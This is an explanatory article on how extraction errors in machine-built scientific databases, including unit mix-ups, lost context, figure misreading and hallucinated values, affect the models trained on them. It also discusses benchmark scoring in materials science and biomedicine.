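# Error propagation from machine-extracted scientific databases into later models

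## From published papers to training data

A machine-extracted database is a structured dataset that software compiles from publications, with or without human checks afterwards. In a human-curated database, people read the papers and enter the values themselves. Materials scientists, chemists and biomedical researchers now build machine-extracted databases on a large scale and use many of them to train further models. A model trained or tested on such a database is called a downstream model. Extraction software makes mistakes, and any that nobody catches can end up in a downstream model's training data.

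### Why researchers mine papers

For many measured properties, published papers are the only dataset. Some large databases, such as the Materials Project, hold properties calculated from quantum mechanics. But Sundaram, Prusty and Batra (2026) point out in *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* that such databases cannot readily capture synthesis conditions, deliberate impurities or the behaviour of a finished device.

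Organic chemists can search two commercial collections of reactions, SciFinder and Reaxys. Sun and David (2024), in *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights*, knew of no equivalent for inorganic materials, which is why Sun and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory mined some 67,000 synthesis recipes from the literature. Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, found the same gap for electro-optic coefficients, which describe how strongly a voltage changes the way a crystal bends light. Five decades of measurements were scattered across journals in at least three notations. Manoj and colleagues add that a material with unusually good performance has often appeared in one paper and in no database, so anyone looking for exceptional materials needs the papers.

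According to *Table-Based Text Parsing Methods for Polymer Science*, most large experimental databases in materials science were curated by hand, which often took several working lifetimes. After that much work, the owners had little reason to give the data away.

### One measurement, step by step

In an invented but typical case, a group makes a lithium garnet, a ceramic that conducts lithium ions and might replace the liquid in a battery, and measures its ionic conductivity. A table in the paper lists the value as 1.2, in the row "S3" under the heading "σ (mS/cm)". The caption gives the temperature, and the methods section, two pages earlier, gives the chemical formula of S3. A chemist reading the paper connects these details in half a minute, while an extraction pipeline, the chain of steps that turns a paper into database records, does so in stages.

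The pipeline first needs clean text. Publishers supply many recent articles as XML or HTML, in which tags mark where each table, cell and caption begins. Huang and Cole (2020) downloaded 229,061 papers in these formats for *A database of battery materials auto-generated using ChemDataExtractor*. PDFs are much harder to process because they mostly record where characters sit on the page, without recording which characters belong together. *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs* (2025) concludes that no publicly available parser consistently converts PDFs to plain text without errors. *Exploring LLMs for Scientific Information Extraction Using The SciEx Framework* (2025) notes that tables with merged cells and nested headings are especially difficult because values can end up in the wrong row or column. Sun's group left out papers from before 2000 that existed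 only as scans.

Conversion tools have improved a great deal, but their scores need careful interpretation. In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 configurations on 4,317 pages, largely business and government documents. The best dedicated parser scored 90.1 out of 100 and the best general vision model 85.7. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, which sells the winning parser. Their criticism of older scoring methods is more useful here. Those methods average differences over a whole page, so one wrong digit lowers the score by almost nothing. On one page, a parser invented an entire table of percentages, and an older metric gave that output 98.6, the same score it gave the output without the invented table.

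Once the software has text, it identifies materials, values and units, such as "S3", "1.2" and "mS/cm". Then it has to link them. In a simple table, the row and column provide most of these links. In a sentence such as "S2 and S3 reached 0.4 and 1.2 mS/cm", only the word order shows which number belongs to which sample. The software also has to match the label S3 to a formula. Sundaram and colleagues count this linking of scattered facts among the less developed parts of the process.

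Conductivity depends on many conditions. *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) lists temperature, conducting ion, sample density, processing history, electrode configuration, atmosphere and pressure, among others, and notes that existing repositories rarely store details such as density or sintering conditions.

The pipeline then converts everything to common units and names. Our 1.2 mS/cm becomes 0.0012 S/cm, and "LCO", "LiCoO₂" and "lithium cobalt oxide" become one material. Some builders also convert the conditions. For *Design principles for NASICON super-ionic conductors*, software found the relevant papers and people read the values from them. Where a paper gave only high-temperature conductivities, the researchers extrapolated them to 300 K with the Arrhenius relation, σT = A exp(−Eₐ/kT), in which Eₐ is the activation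 energy, k is Boltzmann's constant and A is a constant of the material. This is reasonable, but the resulting values are extrapolated rather than measured.

Most builders then filter the records and merge repeats. Huang and Cole kept only conductivities between 10⁻²⁰ and 100 S/cm, a range of 22 orders of magnitude. Their 292,313 records contained 214,617 unique combinations of chemical, property and value. Merging repeats prevents a frequently quoted measurement from being counted many times, but it can also erase evidence of real agreement between laboratories or combine values that happen to be equal but come from different conditions. Huang and Cole therefore released both a merged and a full version.

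By this point our measurement has become a record, one database entry, made up of fields:

| Field | Stored entry | Where it stood in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Li₆.₄La₃Zr₁.₄Ta₀.₆O₁₂ | Methods section, through the label S3 |
| Property | Conductivity | Column heading |
| Kind | Ionic | Caption |
| Value | 0.0012 | Table cell, after conversion |
| Unit | S/cm | Column heading, after conversion |
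| Temperature | 25 °C | Caption |
| Sample form | Pressed pellet | Methods section |
| Processing | Sintered at 1,100 °C | Methods section |
| Origin | Measured here, not quoted from elsewhere | Surrounding text |
| Source | Article identifier, table and cell | File metadata and layout |

The last row is the record's provenance, meaning the stored link to the paper, the passage and the processing steps. Huang and Cole kept the article identifier, as well as the raw value and unit alongside the converted ones. They made the database available to download from Figshare, a public repository.

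Someone who downloads the database to train a model usually keeps far fewer columns. The input is the composition, converted to numerical descriptors, and the target is the conductivity. Sundaram and colleagues describe NEMAD, a database of magnetic materials that was used in this way. Its builders extracted 67,573 entries with a language model, trained other models on them to predict the temperatures at which materials change their magnetic state, and used those predictions to pick new candidates from the Materials Project.

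### Three generations of tools

The oldest approach relies on hand-written rules. Swain and Cole's *ChemDataExtractor* toolkit splits text into words, tags each one (noun, number, chemical name) and matches the tags against small grammars. It uses statistical training to recognise chemical names, but people write the patterns that link a name to a value. Huang and Cole's conductivity rule accepts "S" or "mS" followed by "per cm" or "per m", near the word "conductivity", in one of five word orders. Anyone can trace a record back to the rule that produced it. But authors phrase things in ways the rule-writer did not foresee, and the software then misses the value or links it to the wrong name. In Huang and Cole's demonstration, "The voltage of the lithium battery is 3.4V" yields a record of 3.4 V for the chemical "lithium".

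Trained sequence taggers learn the patterns from examples that people have labelled. Sun and David recount that the team behind the synthesis recipes replaced every compound in a sentence with the same placeholder, so that a neural network had to rely on the surrounding words. In a sentence like "a cathode material X was prepared from X and X", a reader can tell which X is the product without knowing any chemistry. The team labelled 834 paragraphs by hand to train the network to make this distinction. Later taggers start from BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of general text. Gilligan, Cobelli and colleagues (2023) adapted it in *A rule-free workflow for the automated generation of databases from scientific literature* to extract band gaps and Curie temperatures (above which magnets lose their magnetism) without grammar rules. These models need new labelled examples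 for each new kind of field. They also process only about 512 word fragments at once, too few to cover a methods section and a results table together.

Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly prompted large language models instead. The user describes the wanted fields in plain language, perhaps adds a few worked examples, and supplies a template for the output. The model can process a whole paper, often including its figures, and the user can change the fields by editing the prompt. The new risk is hallucination, an extracted value or entity that the source does not contain. Sundaram and colleagues give the example of asking for the fracture toughness of alumina without supplying a source passage, which can produce a plausible but unsupported answer. Asking the model to extract the value from a given passage, and to return "null" if the passage has none, works much better. Some pipelines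 add follow-up questions about each value, or use separate models for extraction and checking.

### Precision, recall and the whole record

Researchers score a pipeline by comparing its output with a gold standard, a set of answers that careful human readers have prepared. Suppose the garnet paper contains ten conductivities and the pipeline returns eight records. Six are fully correct, and the other two have a correct number attached to the wrong sample.

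Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct, here 6/8 = 75%. Recall is the share of items in the source that the pipeline extracted correctly, 6/10 = 60%. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

A harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two numbers, so high precision cannot make up for poor recall. Sundaram and colleagues consider low precision the worse fault in a database. Low recall makes the database smaller, while a wrong entry looks like any other until somebody checks it independently.

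Scoring the same eight records on the numbers alone, ignoring the samples, raises precision to 100%, recall to 80% and F1 to 0.89, although the output has not changed. Two published scores are comparable only if both teams counted the same thing as correct.

The gap between the accuracy of single fields and the accuracy of whole records widens with the number of fields. If each field is right with probability p, and mistakes in different fields are independent, a record with k fields is entirely right with probability pᵏ. For the ten fields of our garnet record at 95% each, this probability is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so about four records in ten contain a mistake. To get 95% of records entirely right, each field would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

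This estimate assumes that errors in different fields are independent. If all the errors fell in the same few records, 95% of records would be clean, but if no two errors shared a record, only 50% would be. Swain and Cole's test on 50 chemistry articles allows a rough check. For records of spectra, the precision of the six fields ranged from 93.4% to 100%. Whole records had a precision of 88.3%, close to the 88.7% that independence predicts when the six figures are multiplied. In records of chemical properties, by contrast, every field had perfect precision except the compound name, at 93.5%, so the precision of whole records was also 93.5%.

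More recent and harder tasks show the same pattern. In one diagnostic run of Manoj and colleagues' pipeline, 74% of the extracted numbers were right when taken alone, and nearly half of the false entries were correct numbers stored in the wrong slot. In the later production run, only 51% of the values matched the gold standard in full. Sundaram and colleagues cite a solar-cell pipeline whose F1 fell from 0.69 for pairs of linked items to 0.58 for three and 0.43 for the complete set of four.

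### Where errors arise

Manoj and colleagues sort errors by the stage at which they enter, and the scheme works well beyond their own crystals.

Some values are already wrong in the source paper, so even a flawless extraction pipeline would copy the error. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Literature Data Mislead Artificial Intelligence in Materials Discovery*, checked papers' text against the original plots while building a database of solid electrolytes. One paper's text gives a conductivity of 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ S/cm at 25 °C, but its graph shows that value at close to 30 °C. Text and figure disagreed in 9 of the 83 gel-electrolyte papers they screened.

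Converting papers to text introduces its own errors. In an early version of Manoj and colleagues' pipeline, a step meant to repair spacing instead broke words apart, so that BaTiO₃ became "Ba Ti O", and every later stage worked on the broken text.

Extraction errors happen even when the text is clean. For a paper on cadmium telluride, the same group's software stored an electro-optic coefficient of 110 pm/V instead of the reported 15.5. The "110" came from ⟨110⟩, the crystal direction along which the researchers had cleaved their samples. Hallucination is another error of this kind. Manoj and colleagues confirmed no cases, but they held back three values because the numbers did not appear word for word in their source passages.

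Context loss occurs when a correct number is recorded without the condition needed to interpret it, or with the wrong condition. Huang and Cole's database, for example, does not distinguish ionic from electronic conductivity. A battery electrolyte should conduct ions and block electrons, so a user cannot tell from the record whether a high value is good or bad. Asking the extractor for more detail helps, but it can introduce new errors. When Manoj and colleagues told their extractor to keep conditions in the paper's own words, a later step changed "below 50 K" to exactly 50 K.

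The last class of error comes from converting units and notation. Wang and colleagues found that an electrolyte database already used for machine learning listed a value in S/m as if it were in S/cm, making it 100 times too high. In another of their cases, a paper's text gives a conductivity of 8.54 × 10⁻³ S/cm at 25 °C, and its graph plots ln(σT). At 298 K, that conductivity gives ln(σT) = 0.93 in S/cm and 5.54 in S/m. The plotted point is at 5.54, so the graph uses S/m while the text uses S/cm. Unclear axes can cause even larger errors. Depending on whether an axis was read as log σ, ln(σT) or log(σT), one plotted point gave 7.2 × 10⁻⁴, 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ or 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ S/cm, all believable conductivities for a solid electrolyte.

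### Random and systematic errors

A random error is independent of the errors in other records, as when a smudged scan turns a 3 into an 8 in one table. A systematic error repeats in the same direction because it has a common cause, such as a rule that assigns the wrong unit in every paper that uses a certain heading. Language models also make systematic errors. Sundaram and colleagues describe work on superconductors in which models tended to assign a property to whichever compound the sentence named first.

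Adding more data reduces only random error. If each of n records of one quantity has a shared error b plus independent random errors with standard deviation s, the expected squared error of their average is b² + s²/n, and only the second term shrinks as n grows. Taking the median does not reliably remove shared errors either. Suppose ten papers report the conductivity of our garnet. One lost decimal point barely shifts the median, but if the pipeline misreads S/m as S/cm in six of the ten, the median is wrong by a factor of 100 and the four correct values look like the outliers.

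Huang and Cole considered a precision below 80% sufficient for discovering materials because they expected machine learning to filter out wrong entries as outliers. In the same paper, however, they judged most of the errors left in their database to be systematic, which makes them harder to detect as outliers. A conductivity that is wrong by a factor of 100 usually lies well inside the range their filter accepts, and if one faulty rule has shifted the values for a whole family of similar materials, the wrong value will be consistent with those in neighbouring records.

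## Extraction accuracy in materials science and chemistry

In their review of the field, Sundaram and colleagues put the precision and recall of leading language-model pipelines that extract materials data between the high 80s and the mid-90s per cent. Yet in tests published since late 2025, the best F1 scores range from 27% to 99%. Much of that range comes from which papers were used and how the results were scored, rather than from the software.

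### Randomly chosen papers

The lowest of those scores comes from the test that most resembles real database building. Ning, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature*, drew 200 papers at random from 93,391 materials-science preprints and looked for every band gap, the energy an electron needs to start conducting in a semiconductor. Two people read the papers in parallel and found 220 values in 37 of them. The other 163 papers had none, so the test also measured how often software returns a record when there is nothing to extract.

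The group ran five tools in twelve variants. The two older tools were the rule-based ChemDataExtractor and the BERT tagger from Gilligan's group. The other three used large language models. ChatExtract questions a model about one sentence at a time, then asks it to reconsider its answers. LangChain searches the paper for passages that look relevant and gives the model only those. The researchers uploaded each PDF to Kimi, a commercial chatbot.

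The best variant overall was ChatExtract running on the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5. It returned 99 records, 43 of them correct, giving a precision of 43%, a recall of 20% and an F1 of 27%. No variant had a precision above 53%. The tools were much better at recognising papers without band gaps. All variants except three built on the 2023 model Llama 2 correctly returned nothing for at least 94% of these papers.

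Ning and colleagues sorted the wrong records from all twelve variants into seven classes, with some records falling into two:

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| The value is in the paper but is not a band gap | 461 |
| The material is in the paper but has no band gap there | 394 |
| The description of the material lacks a necessary detail | 294 |
| Hallucination: the material or value is not in the paper | 265 |
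| The value has lost a qualifier, such as the "~" in "~1.45 eV" | 114 |
| The unit is wrong, such as eV for meV | 40 |
| Two materials have swapped values | 14 |

These totals need some care because the three Llama 2 variants, which hallucinated persistently, produced 712 of the 1,126 wrong records. Among the better tools, a common fault was an incomplete description of the material. For example, one paper reports a gap of about 0.7 eV for samarium nitride in its antiferromagnetic phase, and a record that gives the material only as "SmN" counts as wrong. This rule is strict but sensible for a database, since another phase of the same compound can have a different gap.

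The models were old or small even when the study appeared, so its scores are weak evidence of what software could do by the end of 2026. Its findings about documents are more likely to last. The researchers ran every tool on two versions of each paper, the preprint and the publisher's PDF, which had mostly the same wording. The best variant's F1 was 27% on the publishers' versions and 18% on the preprints, while one LangChain variant scored 20% on the publishers' versions and 26% on the preprints.

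To find out why, they gave the LangChain variants ten sentences around the phrase "ZnO band gap (3.4 eV)" in a paper, then progressively longer extracts, up to the full article. Adding text changed where the software split the paper into passages and how it ranked them. An irrelevant passage could then outrank the one with the answer. The passage with the answer was then left out of the model's input, though it sometimes returned when the extract grew again. A pipeline can therefore miss a plainly stated value because of unrelated text elsewhere in the paper.

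### Finding every sample

A band gap is a single number, but alloy researchers usually want composition, heat treatment, microstructure and strength together. One paper may describe several samples that differ only in heat treatment.

In *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature*, Wang, Raj and colleagues (2025) tested extraction on 100 papers about alloys that contain small particles of a second phase. The papers described 396 materials, and the group sought 47 features for each. They used OpenAI's o3-mini in three arrangements. The first extracted everything in a single pass. The second extracted composition and processing, then microstructure, then mechanical properties, and ended with a check. The third used the same stages but added what the researchers call source tracking, which required the model to give the textual basis for every value and passed that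 text to the later stages.

The staged pipeline missed 13 of the 396 materials with source tracking and 43 without it. The single pass missed 37 and added 12 that did not exist, for 49 errors in total (the paper's abstract counts all 49 as missed). Splitting the work into stages therefore lost more materials than the single pass unless the pipeline kept the source passages with the data. For instance, one paper compared "the FSP condition" with "the FSA specimen". By the final check, the pipeline without source tracking no longer had the text that tied these labels to particular alloys, and it dropped one of them.

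Of the 13 remaining omissions, seven were alloys in their original state, which the papers treated mainly as starting points for further processing, and six were samples whose treatment the authors only implied. A model using this database would be trained on slightly too few untreated alloys, which is a small systematic error. The single pass produced 12 non-existent materials, in one case because it mistook a sentence about another group's investigation for a description of the authors' own experiment.

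For individual values, F1 rose from 0.869 with single-pass extraction to 0.886 with staged extraction and 0.959 with source tracking. The "zero false positives" in the abstract refers to whole materials. Precision for individual values was 97.8%, so about one stored value in 45 was wrong.

More recent models have been tested on a harder version of this test, *LitXBench* (Chong and Colindres, 2026), which contains 1,426 values from 19 alloy papers, excluding figures. These papers describe 101 materials but only 68 distinct compositions, so any pipeline that indexes its results by composition will merge samples that were made differently. In one paper, two samples differed only in the pressure applied while the powder was fused.

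The overall score gives half its weight to measured values and the rest to processing steps, the list of materials and the microstructure. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, run through a coding tool, did best, with an F1 of 0.80. It almost always identified the right set of materials (0.98), but was weaker on processing (0.84), measured values (0.74) and microstructure (0.68). Many of the microstructure errors came from indirect statements. One paper on four related alloys discusses one of them and adds that the same features appeared in "the other two". A reader has to work out which two of the remaining three this means, and Gemini left the information out.

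Chong and Colindres then tested easier versions of the task. When they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for one mechanical property at a time, F1 rose to between 0.88 and 0.95. For compositions alone, the best models reached 0.97 to 0.99. They also gave Gemini all the correct measurements and processing conditions in scrambled order, so that it only had to assign them to the right materials, and it scored 0.92. Finding the values and assigning them to materials both cause errors, and asking for everything at once makes the values harder to find.

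GPT-5.2 scored 0.73 when prompted directly but 0.43 when used in KnowMat2, an existing system that extracts and checks its results in three rounds. KnowMat2 organises its results by composition, so it merged or lost many samples. In a run with a different model, it extracted a compressive yield strength correctly, but a later clean-up step that lacked the original context relabelled it as tensile.

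### Tables, equations and figures

Most measured values in alloy papers are in tables, and language models read these well when the property is common. *Automated Extraction of Multicomponent Alloy Data Using Large Language Models* (Sundaram, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes using OpenAI's GPT-4o and its smaller version to extract data from tables in papers on high-entropy alloys, which mix several metals in comparable amounts. F1 was 0.96 on about 1,500 records of mechanical properties. It fell to 0.88 on about 1,800 records from 33 papers that also covered corrosion, electrical, optical and other properties, with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.81.

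Nearly everything the software stored was correct, but it missed about a fifth of the available data. The prompt instructed the model to omit anything uncertain, and the missing data included unusual quantities, such as the steady-state coefficient of friction, for which the pipeline often had no matching name. Anyone who trains a later model on the database will have good coverage of hardness and yield strength but much less of rarer properties.

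Text was harder, with an F1 of 0.83, mainly because alloy formulas can require arithmetic. A paper may describe "Alₓ(CoCrCuFeMnNiTiV)₁₀₀₋ₓ" with x = 20, which means 20% aluminium and 10% of each of the other eight metals. GPT-4o and its smaller version often got this arithmetic wrong and recorded alloys that nobody had made. Newer models may do better. In Chong and Colindres's test, several of them wrote out compositions with an F1 of 0.97 without any special tools, although on a different and much smaller set of papers.

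Rameshbabu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Papers to Property Tables*, compared three ways of obtaining a value within a single pipeline. They used Gemini 3 Pro to look for 37 fields per experiment in 30 papers about spall strength, the tension at which a metal tears apart internally after a shock wave. The model first searched the text and tables. If it did not find a value there, it calculated the value from other reported quantities, using equations in the prompt. It used the figures only if both methods failed.

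Accuracy was 94.9% for text and tables, 92.0% for calculated values and 83.5% for figures. Calculated values can inherit errors from their inputs. In one case the model misread a velocity of 54 m/s as 48 m/s, so the stress it derived from that velocity was also wrong. The paper reports an overall accuracy of 94.7%, although its counts for the separate categories give about 94.3%. Accuracy on figures barely affects either overall percentage, because figures supplied only about 2% of the values.

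Some of the figure errors were large. In one plot, Gemini misread the small type of an axis multiplier as 10⁵ instead of 10⁶, which made every strain rate from that plot ten times too low. In another, it assigned a value to the wrong experiment because the circles overlapped. When the group gave the same task to Claude Opus 4.5, the two models agreed on 89% of the values from text and tables but on only 48% of those from figures. If Gemini was right on 83.5% of the figure values, Claude was right on at most about 64%, unless some of the disagreements were between two acceptable readings.

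By the autumn of 2026, the best models could read a clear plot fairly well. *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on 1,119 questions that each required reading a single value, such as the height of a bar, from a figure in a biology preprint whose underlying data had also been released. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within 5% of the true value on 87.5% of the questions, but within 2% on only 73.8%. Every other model's accuracy fell by between 11 and 24 percentage points at the stricter tolerance.

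Many of the errors were systematic, with models tending to report the nearest labelled tick on the axis. For a bar that ended at 4.99, clearly beyond the last label, eight of the sixteen models answered 4. On logarithmic axes, a small misjudgement of position becomes a large numerical error, as when a model read 300 for a point at 252.59. Conductivity plots often use logarithmic axes, so materials databases are exposed to the same problem.

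Image tools reduce errors in reading figures but do not eliminate them. When Zhang and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 5 crop and enlarge figures and measure distances in pixels, its answers were within 5% of the correct value on 90.0% of 500 reworded questions. With the authors' data tables instead of the figures, it reached 97.4% at about a quarter of the cost. A pipeline should therefore check for a data file before reading values from a plot.

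These scores do not apply to extraction from the drawings in which chemists publish molecules and reactions. Although a numerical value that is 2% off may still be useful to a model, misreading one bond in a drawing produces a different compound, often one that could exist, and checks on numerical ranges will not catch the error. In a reaction scheme, the software must also identify the starting materials and products and match the conditions to the correct arrows.

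### Why the scores are hard to compare

*MatExtractBench* (He, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) is the newest of the materials tests and has some of the lowest scores. It tested fifteen models on two subjects, nanozymes (nanomaterials that act like enzymes) and perovskite solar cells. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen-Max, had an F1 of 36.9% on nanozymes and 52.5% on solar cells. The fifteen did not include any GPT, Claude or Gemini model, and thirteen were small enough for the group to run on its own computers, so the results do not show how well the best available software performs. But the choice of models explains only part of the gap between these results and scores above 90%.

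| Test | Papers | Best or main model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | 200, random | Qwen2.5 14B | Band gaps | Precision 43%, recall 20% |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 | o3-mini | 47 features per alloy | Precision 98%, recall 94% |
| Sundaram and colleagues | 33 | GPT-4o | Alloy properties in tables | Precision 98%, recall 81% |
| Rameshbabu and colleagues | 30 | Gemini 3 Pro | 37 fields per shock experiment | Accuracy 83–95%, by type of source |
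| Chong and Colindres | 19 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Whole alloy records | Precision 80%, recall 81% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,066 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Single values in figures | 87.5% within 5% |
| He and colleagues | 380 on nanozymes | Qwen-Max | 23 fields per nanozyme | Precision 75%, recall 24% |

Wang and colleagues count a wrong value only as a false entry, while He and colleagues also count it as a failure to find the true value. Suppose a set of papers contains 100 values, and the software gets 80 right, gets 10 wrong and leaves 10 blank. Precision is 80/90 under both rules. Under the first rule, recall is 80/90 and F1 is 89%. Under the second, recall is 80/100 and F1 is 84%. By the usual definition of recall, Wang's 94% could be as low as 92%.

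Blank fields affect accuracy more. Rameshbabu and colleagues counted a blank field as correct if the paper did not report the value. If our imaginary papers also leave 100 fields unreported and the software correctly leaves all of them empty, its accuracy is (80 + 100)/200 = 90%. With 300 unreported fields, accuracy rises to 95%, although the software still gets only 80 of the 100 reported values right. Correct blanks matter in a database because they show that the software is not inventing values, but a score that includes them measures something different from precision and recall.

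He and colleagues' rules have the opposite effect, because a model lost points for following its instructions. For nanozymes, the prompt required a yes or no for each of eleven chemical elements and allowed no empty fields, but the gold standard left an element blank when the paper did not settle the matter. Any answer for that element then counted as a false entry.

The studies also used different tolerances. Rameshbabu's group accepted numerical values within 0.5% of the reference, which is very strict for values read from a plot. Zhang's reviewers, who measured points by hand with a digitising tool, asked for a second look only when their reading differed from the source data by more than 2%. Part of the 16.5% error rate for figures in the shock-physics test could therefore reflect small differences between two reasonable readings. The 0.5% limit may also not have been applied consistently.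 The paper describes a velocity of 590 m/s as within tolerance, although the source value is 594 m/s, a difference of 0.67%.

Some tests give the software part of the answer. He et al. supplied the name of each material, so the models did not have to find the samples, the step on which the pipelines in Wang's study differed. Other tests use single sentences that already contain the material and the value. In Ning's papers, 70 of the 220 records needed information from more than one sentence, and the two older tools, ChemDataExtractor and the BERT tagger, got none of these right.

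The workflow around a model can affect extraction accuracy more than the choice of model. In their main workflow, He and colleagues cleared each solar-cell paper out of a searchable store before adding the next. When they let the papers accumulate instead, Qwen-Max's F1 score fell from 52.5% to 2.4%. The search probably returned passages from the wrong papers, but the group did not trace individual errors to confirm this.

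Scores also vary between repeated runs of the same model. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports five runs in which models extracted calcium-binding measurements from papers. GPT-5.5 scored between 94.1% and 96.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 89.0% and 93.8%. Gemini's average was 91.4%, so a single run could have scored up to 2.4 points above or below it. Numerical binding strengths were easier to extract than contextual fields, such as those concerning the muscle protein troponin, which fits the pattern in the alloy papers.

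### Mistakes in the gold standard

All these scores depend on the reference answers being right. Sundaram's alloy group took some of its reference answers from tables in published review articles, because experts had compiled these from many papers. When the software's output differed from a review, the researchers checked the original papers and found that the review was sometimes wrong. One review omitted an alloy, AlCoCrMoFeNi, that its source plainly describes, and some of its other entries gave incorrect processing conditions. The group therefore credited the software with correct records that the review lacked. It also excluded records that depended on parts of the papers the software had not received. This is a fair way to test the software, but the scores then don't reflect how much data the resulting database will lack.

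Chong and Colindres had one person extract all the values in their gold standard to keep them consistent, then used language models to search for mistakes. The models found dozens that people had missed after several readings, and a few more turned up during testing. For the 18 papers also covered by an established human-curated alloy dataset, only 87.4% of the measured values matched between the two collections.

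Ning's and Wang's groups also corrected their reference answers after comparing them with the software's output. This makes the reference answers more accurate, but it can favour the software because only disagreements prompt someone to recheck the paper. If the human reader was wrong, the correction raises the software's score. A mistake that the reader and the software both made goes unnoticed and counts as a correct answer.

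### From test papers to the whole literature

Most of these tests use papers that suit extraction. He and colleagues kept 380 of 1,742 nanozyme papers, partly on the basis of how completely the experiments were reported. Zhang and colleagues kept 3,894 of 22,541 figure panels, those whose values they could reconstruct reliably from the released data. While writing the questions, their software also discarded any point where its reading of the figure differed from the reconstructed value by 15% or more. This removed mismatched data files, but probably some hard figures too.

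Extraction accuracy can fall when a tool is applied to a new subject. Sundaram's review reports that ChemDataExtractor, with rules tuned on organic chemistry, had 90% precision in that field. When researchers applied the same rules to papers on magnetic transition temperatures in inorganic materials, precision fell to 66%. New rules learned from about 500 example sentences later raised it to 82%. Language models do not depend on fixed phrases as these rules do, but the drop from 0.96 for mechanical properties to 0.88 for more varied alloy properties suggests that a change of subject can also reduce their accuracy.

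Extraction tools can also return false records from papers that have nothing to extract, and most tests leave such papers out. The best variant in Ning's study wrongly returned something for 5 of the 163 papers without band gaps, or 3%. Suppose a builder runs a tool with the same error rate on 10,000 papers, of which only 100 report the property. If the tool reads those 100 perfectly, it would get a perfect score on a test that used only them. But it would also return false records from about 300 of the other 9,900, so three quarters of the papers in the database should not be there.

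Finally, a gold standard records what a paper reports, which may be wrong. In one paper in Chong and Colindres's collection, a table labels a set of measurements "fracture strain", the stretch at which a sample breaks. But the paper's stress–strain curves show that the numbers are the strain at maximum load. Because the test uses only text and tables, the gold standard keeps the original label, and software that corrected it would lose points.

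Zhang and colleagues found eight figures that disagreed with the data their authors had released. In one, the printed bar ends at about 7.7, but the data put its end at 8.28. GPT-5.6 Sol's readings matched the printed figure in all eight. The readings were correct extractions, but a database built from them would still contradict the released data.

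## Extraction accuracy in biomedicine, and how often people err

Biomedical researchers often want to extract claims rather than numbers, such as that a drug treats a disease or that one protein activates another. They store each claim as a triple of subject, relation and object, and they call a large set of linked triples a knowledge graph. A triple has only three fields, so it should be easier to extract correctly than the ten-field garnet record. But one wrong field can turn a true claim into its opposite, for example by replacing "activates" with "inhibits", and a range check can't catch that error.

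Curators cannot cover the literature by hand. *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale* (Bachman, Gyori and Sorger, 2023) reports that Pathway Commons combines 22 human-curated databases but, by its creators' estimate, covers only 1–3% of the available papers.

### Relations between genes, drugs and diseases

One of the largest sets of triples comes from SemRep, a rule-based program from the US National Library of Medicine (NLM). SemRep reads PubMed abstracts one sentence at a time, matches phrases to a medical vocabulary, and uses verbs and prepositions to work out how they relate. NLM collected the results in a database called SemMedDB. The final version, from 2024, held more than 130 million triples, according to *Remembering Thomas C. Rindflesch*. NLM will not update it again, according to the *SemMedDB download* page, but researchers still use it. For example, *A knowledge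 graph–driven literature-based discovery framework for drug repurposing in aplastic anaemia* uses it to look for new treatments. *KGML-xDTD*, a drug-repurposing model, was trained with SemMedDB's "treats" triples as true examples.

The most comprehensive test of SemRep used 500 sentences drawn at random from 308 abstracts, in which annotators had marked 1,371 triples. *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep* (Kilicoglu, Rosemblat et al., 2020) reports 55% precision and 34% recall when only exact matches are counted. Some of the mismatches were due to the test, because the vocabulary contains near-duplicate concepts and the annotators had missed or mislabelled some triples. After allowing for both problems, precision was 69% and recall was 42%. If that precision holds across SemMedDB, about 40 million of its triples are wrong.

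The same paper also reports 90% precision in a second test, on 500 abstracts about diseases caused by chemicals. Recall was only 24%, or 35% for relations stated within one sentence. The 90% figure is a poor guide to SemMedDB as a whole, because a triple counted as false only if both its chemical and its disease matched entries in the answer key. When SemRep mistook a word for an unrelated concept, the resulting triple usually matched nothing and was left out of the count, even though such mistakes were the largest source of error in the first test.

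Ming, Zhang and Kilicoglu trained a BERT-type model to find relations that SemRep misses (*Enhancing the coverage of SemRep using a relation classification approach*, 2024). On most of the same 500 sentences, its recall was 81% and its precision 62%. The model started from entities that were already marked, so this recall doesn't reflect errors in marking entities, the step at which SemRep most often fails. They also ran the model on 12,000 abstracts and checked 506 triples that SemRep had not found, of which two thirds were correct. They calculate that the model could double the size of SemMedDB, which would also roughly double the number of wrong triples in it.

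Large language models do better, at least on narrow subjects. In *An evidence-weighted knowledge framework with path-aware reasoning for personalized lifestyle management*, Kang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V3.2-Exp a fixed list of 13 entity types and 14 relation types. On 200 abstracts about lifestyle and chronic disease, its precision was about 88% and its recall about 90% in each of three runs.

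Two language models can both extract with high precision and still build different databases. Xie, Fang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus*, gave four language models the same prompt and the same 9,978 abstracts on cancer immunotherapy. Experts judged 138 of 151 sampled triples correct, or 91%. Yet any two of the four graphs shared only 6–11% of their combined triples, and between two thirds and three quarters of each model's triples appeared in no other graph. Some of this difference may come from wording, since two models can name the same thing differently. But the number of triples also ranged from 20,122 to 45,957, so the models clearly differed in what they extracted. Later models trained on different graphs would therefore learn from different selections of the literature, even if every triple were true.

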